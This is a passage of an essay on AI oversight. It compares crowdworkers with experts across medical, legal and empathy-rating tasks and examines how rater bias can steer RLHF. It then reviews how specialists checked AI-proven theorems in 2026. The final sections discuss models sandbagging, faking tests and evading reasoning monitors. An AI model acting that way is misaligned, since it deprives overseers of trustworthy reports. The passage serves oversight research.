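| Run | Individual votes right on normal eyes | Majority right on normal eyes | Individual votes right overall | Majority right overall |
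|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, first run | 36% | 11% | 58% | 49% |
| Good record, first run | 44% | 36% | 61% | 63% |
| Anyone, second run | 40% | 23% | 60% | 56% |
| Good record, second run | 36% | 8% | 58% | 47% |

In three of the four runs, the majority was less accurate than a typical individual vote. Workers tended to suspect disease in normal eyes, and they voted almost unanimously that many of these eyes were abnormal. The majority labeled all the diseased eyes correctly, so a test using only those eyes would have missed the errors.

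The majority rule discarded some useful information in the votes. In the first run, every diseased eye got at least 70% "abnormal" votes, while some normal eyes got as few as 30%. Requiring 70% instead of a bare majority would have correctly classified some more normal eyes without missing a diseased one. But the researchers could find this threshold only because experts had already labelled the photographs.

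Crowdworkers did better with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the back of the eye. In *Rapid Grading of Fundus Photographs for Diabetic Retinopathy Using Crowdsourcing* (2014), Brady, Villanti and colleagues collected ten votes on each of 19 photographs. When workers only had to say whether an eye was normal, 81% of their votes were right. The consensus was right on all 12 abnormal eyes and five of the seven normal ones.

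Crowdworkers on the same platform did much worse when they had to grade the disease as mild, moderate or severe. Only 51% of individual votes were right, and the most common answer was right for 11 of the 19 photographs. In another test, with 500 votes on each of four photographs, people tended to call every abnormal eye moderate. Accuracy usually stopped improving after seven to ten votes, so having too few voters was not the problem.

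Brady and colleagues then tried to improve the grading. They added a second normal example because people had mistaken visible blood vessels for disease, explained the signs more clearly, and later recruited crowdworkers with better records. After these changes, the most common answer was never right for more than 11 of the 19 photographs. Averaging the grades gave a more hopeful result. The number right rose from five to ten in the best attempt, but with so few photographs this could be luck.

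A larger study, *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, collected 5,389 annotations of 84 photographs from people who had done a short training exercise. They recognised 87% of the abnormal eyes and 71% of the normal ones. Their accuracy was about the same as in the glaucoma study for abnormal eyes and far higher for normal ones.

The difference probably has more to do with the task than with the people. A layperson who has seen an example of bleeding in the eye can look for it in other photographs. One of the main signs of glaucoma is a thin rim around the optic nerve, and recognising it requires knowing how much the rim varies between healthy people, which four examples cannot teach. Mitry and colleagues suggest that future studies put more effort into showing people the range of normal eyes. Grading severity is similar, because a person needs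 to have seen many mild and severe cases to know what "moderate" means.

### Crowds reading medical text

Labeling medical text does not always require medical expertise. In *CODA-19* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 248 crowdworkers labeled almost 11,000 abstracts of coronavirus-related research. Nine workers marked each piece of text in an abstract as background, purpose, method, finding or other. On a sample of 129 abstracts, their majority label matched a biomedical expert's 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.74).

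A second expert, a computer scientist from an adjacent field, matched the biomedical expert 85% of the time (0.79), only slightly better than the crowd. Recognising a finding, as opposed to judging whether it is true, apparently takes little knowledge of biology, since phrases like "we found that" signal it.

Training and screening may also have improved the crowdworkers' accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier project with a similar labelling scheme in which crowdworkers were right only 59% of the time, though that project labelled single words, so the scores are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues required people to watch a five-minute video and complete a tutorial, sent them feedback, and removed those whose work was consistently poor. To find poor workers, they looked for people who often disagreed with the majority. This is sensible when most people are right, but it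 could remove the few accurate workers when most share a misconception.

On another task, medical knowledge caused some mistakes. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty, 2017) compared crowdworkers with third-year medical students on 975 sentences from medical papers. Both groups decided whether a sentence stated a particular relation between two terms, such as one causing or treating the other. Fifteen crowdworkers and one student read each sentence.

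The F1 score counts both missed and false relations as errors. The crowd scored 0.91 for causes and the students 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance. For treatments, the crowd scored 0.97 and the students 0.91, a statistically significant difference.

One sentence said that someone was the first to describe "the relation between" haemophilia and a joint disease. The students knew that haemophilia causes the joint disease and wrongly marked the sentence as saying so. Crowdworkers made a different kind of mistake. Some read that "influenza treatments such as antivirals and antibiotics" are sometimes recommended, and marked antivirals as a treatment for antibiotics. Because so many people read each sentence, mistakes like this seldom won the vote.

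The comparison favours the crowd in some ways. It compares up to 15 people with one student, who was not yet a doctor. Where the crowd and the student agreed, the researchers also generally accepted their answer, so a mistake that both made would not count against either. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and left out sentences they could not decide on. Still, the result illustrates how experts can do worse on a question about wording because they answer the question about medicine instead.

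In these medical studies, how well crowds did depended more on the kind of judgement than on the subject. They did well when the evidence was visible and a short explanation told them what to look for, but badly when they had to compare what they saw with a range of cases they had never seen. This fits the finding in the psychology of expertise that recognition takes practice. Much of what people would want to judge in a superhuman AI's work, such as whether a safety argument leaves out something important, is closer to the cases where crowds did badly.

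### Recognising a dismissive reply

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how well laypeople judge whether a reply shows empathy. It used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and several language models answered 21 questions about the replies. The questions came from four questionnaires, each used on a different set of conversations.

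In one conversation, the reply included "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts. The other three thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or showed understanding.

In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. The experts never contradicted each other in this way. One crowdworker in a group of about three was enough for a conversation to count, so the 48% is not the share of crowdworkers who were wrong. But crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, so their disagreement with the experts was not just random.

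Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between the experts and the crowd, and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap, nor did the hour of training that the labellers of one set of conversations had received.

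The crowdworkers were not necessarily wrong where they disagreed with the experts. Some questions asked how understood or cared for a reply would make the person seeking support feel, and for part of the data those people had rated this themselves. On six of the questionnaire's nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did (a median of 0.33 compared with 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may have been too polite. That is possible, but a person's own answer about whether they felt understood is hard to dismiss. The experts' standard is more convincing for whether a reply followed good practice.

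### Crowdworkers, students and language models

The empathy study also raises a practical problem for sandwiching. The model's labels were already about as close to the experts' labels as the experts' were to each other's, while the crowdworkers' labels were much further from the experts'. Crowdworkers can still serve as the weaker overseers on such a task, but the experts are little better at it than the model.

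*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found much the same in political science. It used one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text was about taxes or contained negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, each labelled 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts, and 165 crowdworkers each labelled 20 texts from one of the studies. All worked from the same written instructions.

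The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with the students of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and those models' averages were between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did on both groups of tasks.

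Much of the disagreement came from unclear texts and instructions. The models and crowdworkers were also more divided where the students were split. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the students (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. An experimenter who saw only that laypeople disagreed with experts on that task might have blamed the laypeople's lack of knowledge instead of the instructions.

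Crowdworkers did worse than models that had read the same instructions, so unclear instructions cannot explain the gap. Nakamura and colleagues had predicted this gap because crowdworkers have less incentive to pay attention. Crowdworkers may also have lacked background knowledge, and the study does not separate the two causes. The crowdworkers also saw an unusual mixture of texts. Half were the ones the models agreed on most, and half were the ones the models agreed on least.

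The students are a weaker standard than specialists would be, since they had no practice at these tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. A comparison of some of their labels with those of the original researchers and subject specialists found no sign that the students disagreed with these experts more than with each other. Still, a model that agrees with the students could be wrong, since even a model and a political scientist could share an interpretation that the text's writer would reject.

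### When the experts disagree

Expert disagreement limits how well any overseer can score. If two specialists give the same answer only 85% of the time, a layperson who matches one of them 82% of the time is doing almost as well as the other specialist. Readers can't estimate this limit from studies that report only one expert's labels or a consensus that experts reached by discussion. In the glaucoma study, for example, the researchers kept a normal photograph only if its graders all agreed, although they noted that graders of the optic disc often agree poorly.

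Doctors can agree very well when their task is narrow. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts, who could see the official answers, to mark language models' answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect. On 15 control questions, the experts' kappa was 0.92 after the researchers removed one person whose judgements were out of line with the rest, and it would presumably have been lower with that person included.

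The experts also threw out 167 of the 1,200 items because the question was unclear, outdated or otherwise invalid. Their high agreement shows that doctors can reliably compare an answer with a reference, which is easier than agreeing on a diagnosis without one. Such marking also depends on the reference being correct, and some of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

Lawyers comparing whole documents agreed much less. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each of 30 tasks, such as summarizing a court order, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote versions under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers read two versions at a time and chose the better one.

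A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lawyers mostly saw different examples of each quality level, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between documents. They preferred the version with the higher intended quality 67% of the time. When they scored each version against a detailed checklist written by other legal experts, that version scored higher only 54% of the time.

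The better versions were usually longer, so the researchers had the weaker versions rewritten to be longer than the better ones and asked some of the lawyers to compare them again. They estimate that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better versions was associated with length. This is not necessarily a bias, because a thorough legal document often has to be long. But laypeople also find longer explanations more satisfying, and the result suggests that years of practice may not fully remove this tendency.

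The lawyers' 66% and the empathy experts' 0.58 also suggest that a single expert is a poor reference for this kind of work. Using the majority label from several experts would reduce the scatter, but it would not remove a preference that most experts share, for the same reason that voting did not help the crowd judge normal eyes.

### What a model learns from lay raters

Lay labels can be good training data when labelers don't all make the same mistakes. Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one set of labels from several crowdworkers did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. Combining several workers' labels may have diluted their individual biases. Both programs predicted poorly, with average correlations with the other experts' ratings of 0.14 for the crowdworker-trained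 program and 0.12 for the expert-trained one.

Dumitrache and colleagues found a similar result with medical sentences. A program trained on the crowd's labels scored 0.64 for causes and 0.85 for treatments, and one trained on the students' labels scored 0.64 and 0.83. Their method gave less weight to sentences on which the crowdworkers disagreed. This handles ambiguous sentences well, but a mistake that all the crowdworkers share gets full weight because it looks like a clear case.

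RLHF differs from this in an important way. Those programs learned to imitate labels on a fixed set of sentences. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers raters will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. A common formula links rewards to preferences:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward for A − reward for B))

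Suppose that 70% of lay raters prefer an answer that confidently recommends antibiotics for a cold to one that correctly advises against them. To predict that 70%, the reward model has to score the wrong answer about 0.85 higher. If the language model is trained strongly enough to maximize this score, it will recommend antibiotics nearly every time, even though 30% of the raters preferred the correct answer. Hiring a thousand raters instead of ten would only make the estimate of the 0.85 gap more precise.

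Careless raters do less harm than raters who consistently favour wrong answers. If a fifth of raters choose at random and 80% of the rest prefer the correct answer, 74% of choices will still favour the correct answer. A reward model trained on those choices would still score the correct answer higher, but by a smaller margin. For training, the direction of lay raters' mistakes therefore matters more than how often they agree with experts.

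The studies suggest some ways that raters' mistakes could bias a model. A model trained on labels from crowdworkers like those in the empathy study could score well for replies that experts find dismissive. One trained on the public's ratings of medical advice might be rewarded almost as much for inaccurate answers as for accurate ones, since readers approved both at similar rates. One trained on lawyers' preferences could learn to write longer documents whether or not the extra length was useful. Developers can check for such bias by having several experts rate a random sample of the same answers and seeing whether the original raters' mistakes tend in the same direction. This works only while the experts can still tell which answer is better.

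## What happens when experts themselves check stronger AI

Models now outscore both the experts and the overseers on many of the question sets researchers have used for sandwiching. The top model score on GPQA Diamond is 96.3%, well above every published expert score.

Experts can't grade a model that outperforms them just by comparing its answers with their own. Suppose an expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the model would be right on 19 of those. By the expert's marking, the model would score only 77%.

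Reference answers that several people have argued over are better than one expert's, but they can still be wrong. A model that scores 96.3% on Diamond has about seven answers marked wrong, and the experts in *FindTheFlaws* disputed the same number of reference answers. These may not be the same seven questions, but the score alone can no longer show whether the model or the answer key is wrong. Researchers would need another check, such as a laboratory test, a later outcome or a formal proof.

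Mathematics in late 2026 is the closest example so far of the situation sandwiching is meant to imitate. AI systems proved theorems that no human had managed to prove, and specialists then had to work out what the systems had done. Nobody knows how often these specialists would have accepted a wrong proof, because these were not experiments.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 groups of mathematical problems. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

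In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, one might require Ben's shift to come straight after Anna's in a cycle of morning, afternoon and night. If some rota meets every constraint, a computer can find it quickly by trying each shift for Anna and following the consequences. The problem gets harder when no rota meets them all. According to the unique games conjecture, if variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some solution meets 99% of the constraints from one in which no solution meets more than 1%.

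The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, started reading the paper that night. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her text messages. She found a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, unlike the codes she knew from earlier attempts. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the central device was for, it pieced together an answer from claims all over the paper.

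One of her complaints was that the paper relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. A layperson would not have known that the paper needed to discuss this.

Moshkovitz could know that the proof was correct without resolving this, because OpenAI had also released a version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human.

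*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the new device in more detail. Proofs in this area replace each variable with a large table of values and use a random test to check that the table encodes a single answer. The test adds noise, which should almost never change the result for a table that does encode a single answer but should expose one that doesn't. In 2018, researchers proposed more complicated tests for this purpose but could not combine them with the rest of a proof. The AI kept the simpler kind of test and changed the noise.

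This let the AI use an existing theorem unchanged, along with several other known tools. Xie's judgement that the device is new was based on AI readings and literature searches, so it is weaker evidence than a specialist's judgement, but it fits Moshkovitz's first impression. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model took up the conjecture as a step towards a different problem it had been given.

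Most of the October papers had no complete machine check. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 problems. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues". People still have to find the errors in those results by reading, and some of the papers are nearly 200 pages long.

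### The invariant subspace counterexample

The second case was much shorter. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. Every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space has one. An infinite-dimensional Hilbert space still has lengths and angles. The invariant subspace problem is whether every linear transformation of such a space has an invariant subspace too, provided it stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. The subspace has to be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences, and it can't be just zero or the whole space.

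Human experts had already had trouble checking each other's work on the invariant subspace problem. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes. Within days someone found a gap that Gallardo and Cowen could not close, and they withdrew the proof. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a more general class of spaces, also offered a proof that the answer was yes. Three years later, other mathematicians had still not confirmed it.

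On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, proving that the answer is no. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers had then read it, confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation.

The paper builds a transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, and shows that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. While working on the proof, Claude had read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay in place under every transformation that commutes with the original one. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks with projections that commute with the transformation. Any such projection provides an invariant subspace, so this method could not have answered the harder question.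 Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations.

A specialist can say fairly precisely what is new in the construction. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of it within days.

Anthropic also supplied a Lean version. According to its files, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. The files list the differences, such as a weaker kind of limit in the construction and an extra factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers. It also traced the definitions to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert space and not the more general spaces for which counterexamples have existed since the 1980s.

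Its most instructive test was to delete the word "closed" from the theorem. The altered theorem is false, because starting with one vector, applying the transformation repeatedly and taking all finite combinations of the results gives an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. Lean rejected the altered theorem's proof. A reader who did not know why "closed" mattered could have missed its absence, and might not have thought of this test.

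### What a proof checker leaves to people

Even someone who knows no mathematics can run Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, that person can be confident that the theorem in the file is proved, but not that it is the theorem they wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list can be formally proved to always return a list in alphabetical order.

A committee of physicists found a gap of this kind in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern description of the forces inside atomic nuclei. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed the right theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, and Lean could not have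 detected either problem.

Experts also improved proofs that an AI had produced. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) is about writing numbers as sums of fractions such as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6. An AI had proved one theorem with an elaborate argument that took up four sections of its paper, then proved another by a simpler method. The simpler method also proved the first theorem, but the AI apparently missed this. The mathematicians who noticed it say that experts mainly want to know what a paper's new ideas are, and that the AI's writing made this hard to tell.

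The Komlós conjecture had a similar history. It holds that the vectors in any collection, each no longer than 1, can be added or subtracted so that every coordinate of the total stays within a fixed constant of zero, however many vectors there are. According to *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026), the first proof apparently came from an AI research agent called Odin. A later AI-assisted proof lowered the constant from about 7.5 to 6.9. Afonso Bandeira then showed that much of the advanced mathematics was unnecessary if the exact constant did not matter, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof.

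These mathematicians could follow the definitions, compare the argument with previous attempts and ask whether a simpler one would do, things the lay overseers in earlier experiments mostly could not do. They also had weeks to work and could consult colleagues, while some of the lay overseers had only a few minutes per question, so expertise alone does not explain the mathematicians' better result.

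Most medical and legal judgements have no equivalent of Lean. A program could check whether one clause of a contract contradicts another, but not whether a court will find the contract fair. It could check a diagnosis against a written guideline, but the patient may have left out a symptom. In such a field, a specialist less accurate than the model would be in much the same position as Moshkovitz on the first night, without a certificate to rely on.

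### Testing whether the overseers understand

Moshkovitz's first night also shows that people can have good reason to accept a result before anyone understands it. This is mostly an inconvenience for a theorem, but it is riskier when the result is a change to how a company trains its next model. An October 2026 proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, would have auditors test whether the people responsible for such work understand it.

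Auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and study it before telling the team. They would then call a meeting at short notice. It would last perhaps 90 minutes and run like a thesis defence. The team could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For example, if an AI had proposed a new mix of training data, an auditor might ask why the team accepted it, what else they tried and which results did not fit.

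At least one person on the team must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the software's behaviour and the research process. The team needs only a good familiarity with the findings and their analysis, and does not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field generally understands.

Auditors would grade the team as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team had fixed the gap, and repeated failures would lead to stricter measures. The audits would mainly detect a general loss of understanding. If auditors choose work at random and a share *f* of it would fail, the chance that *n* audits find at least one failure is:

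1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Seventeen audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. To reach 99% at the 5% rate, auditors would need about 90 audits or some clue about where to look.

The proposal responds partly to the amount of AI-written work. In open-source AI projects, according to the paper, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code changes had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and AI laboratories may work differently. But an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

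Most lay oversight experiments scored only final answers, but an audit would measure participants' understanding directly. Researchers could add one to these experiments by taking the model away after each question and asking participants to explain what would have changed their minds.

However, a team could explain an experiment clearly and still be wrong, and its auditors could share the mistake. The exemption for root causes is reasonable, since nobody can explain them well yet, but it leaves out some of what an overseer would most want to know about a dangerous model. Nobody has piloted the audits yet, so it is unknown how often two auditors would give the same grade.

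### When a model might withhold effort

Overseers in lay experiments usually have to decide whether an answer is right, but they may also need to know whether the model did the work properly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that researchers who pay too little attention to AI output are less likely to notice incomplete implementations or faked tests. A model could also hold back effort and present the result as its best work.

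Someone who sees a single weak result could easily conclude that the task was hard. Developers could look for withheld effort by giving a model many matched tasks that they can grade and changing only the stated purpose of the work. Overseers would have less idea of what a full effort should produce on a problem that no human could solve.

Reading a model's reasoning might expose a decision to hold back, but the method is not fully reliable. OpenAI concludes in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

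### The five assumptions on present systems

On several standard tests, we can no longer assume that a single expert will score results correctly. In mathematics, proof checkers have largely replaced this assumption with a weaker one, that experts can tell whether a formal statement matches what they mean. The Yang–Mills case supports the weaker assumption, since the physicists noticed that a theorem fell short. But these physicists were among the most accomplished in their field, and nobody has measured how often ordinary specialists would notice such a problem.

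Mathematics offers the best evidence so far that people can learn what a stronger AI knows. Specialists explained the invariant subspace construction within days and found simpler proofs of the Komlós conjecture. But a written proof already puts everything needed for its conclusion into symbols, so these successes give little evidence about whether an AI could explain a judgement like a radiologist's. They are also the cases people chose to write about, out of hundreds of released results.

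It is harder to say whether the gap was in knowledge or in reasoning. The AI systems found arguments that specialists had missed for decades, which looks like better reasoning. But specialists could later follow and simplify at least some of those arguments. Overseers may therefore find it easier to manage an AI that is better at finding ideas than one whose ideas they can't follow. The longest October papers, particularly those without a Lean version, would be a better test of whether specialists can follow the AI's arguments.

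The assumption that the model is not trying to mislead its judge is still largely untested. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra could evade monitors when told to, but not that it would choose to. Sandwiching experiments rarely include a model that withholds effort. Lean would reject a false proof from a dishonest model, but it would have nothing to check if the model claimed it could not find a proof. Experimenters could test whether overseers can detect withheld effort by secretly instructing a model to do poor work on some tasks and asking overseers to identify those tasks. However, a model that follows such an instruction may behave differently from one that holds back without being told to.

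The assumption that findings from a small gap carry over to a larger one has been only partly tested. Experts can check some work that no expert could produce, so oversight did not fail as soon as AI surpassed the best humans at finding proofs. This case is the small step in Cotra's argument, and it comes from a field with unusually good checks. The lay experiments mostly concern fields without such checks, and no comparable observations exist yet of doctors or lawyers overseeing a model that clearly exceeds every specialist. A fair test would give mathematicians AI-written proofs, some of them subtly wrong, and withhold the Lean results until they had judged the proofs.
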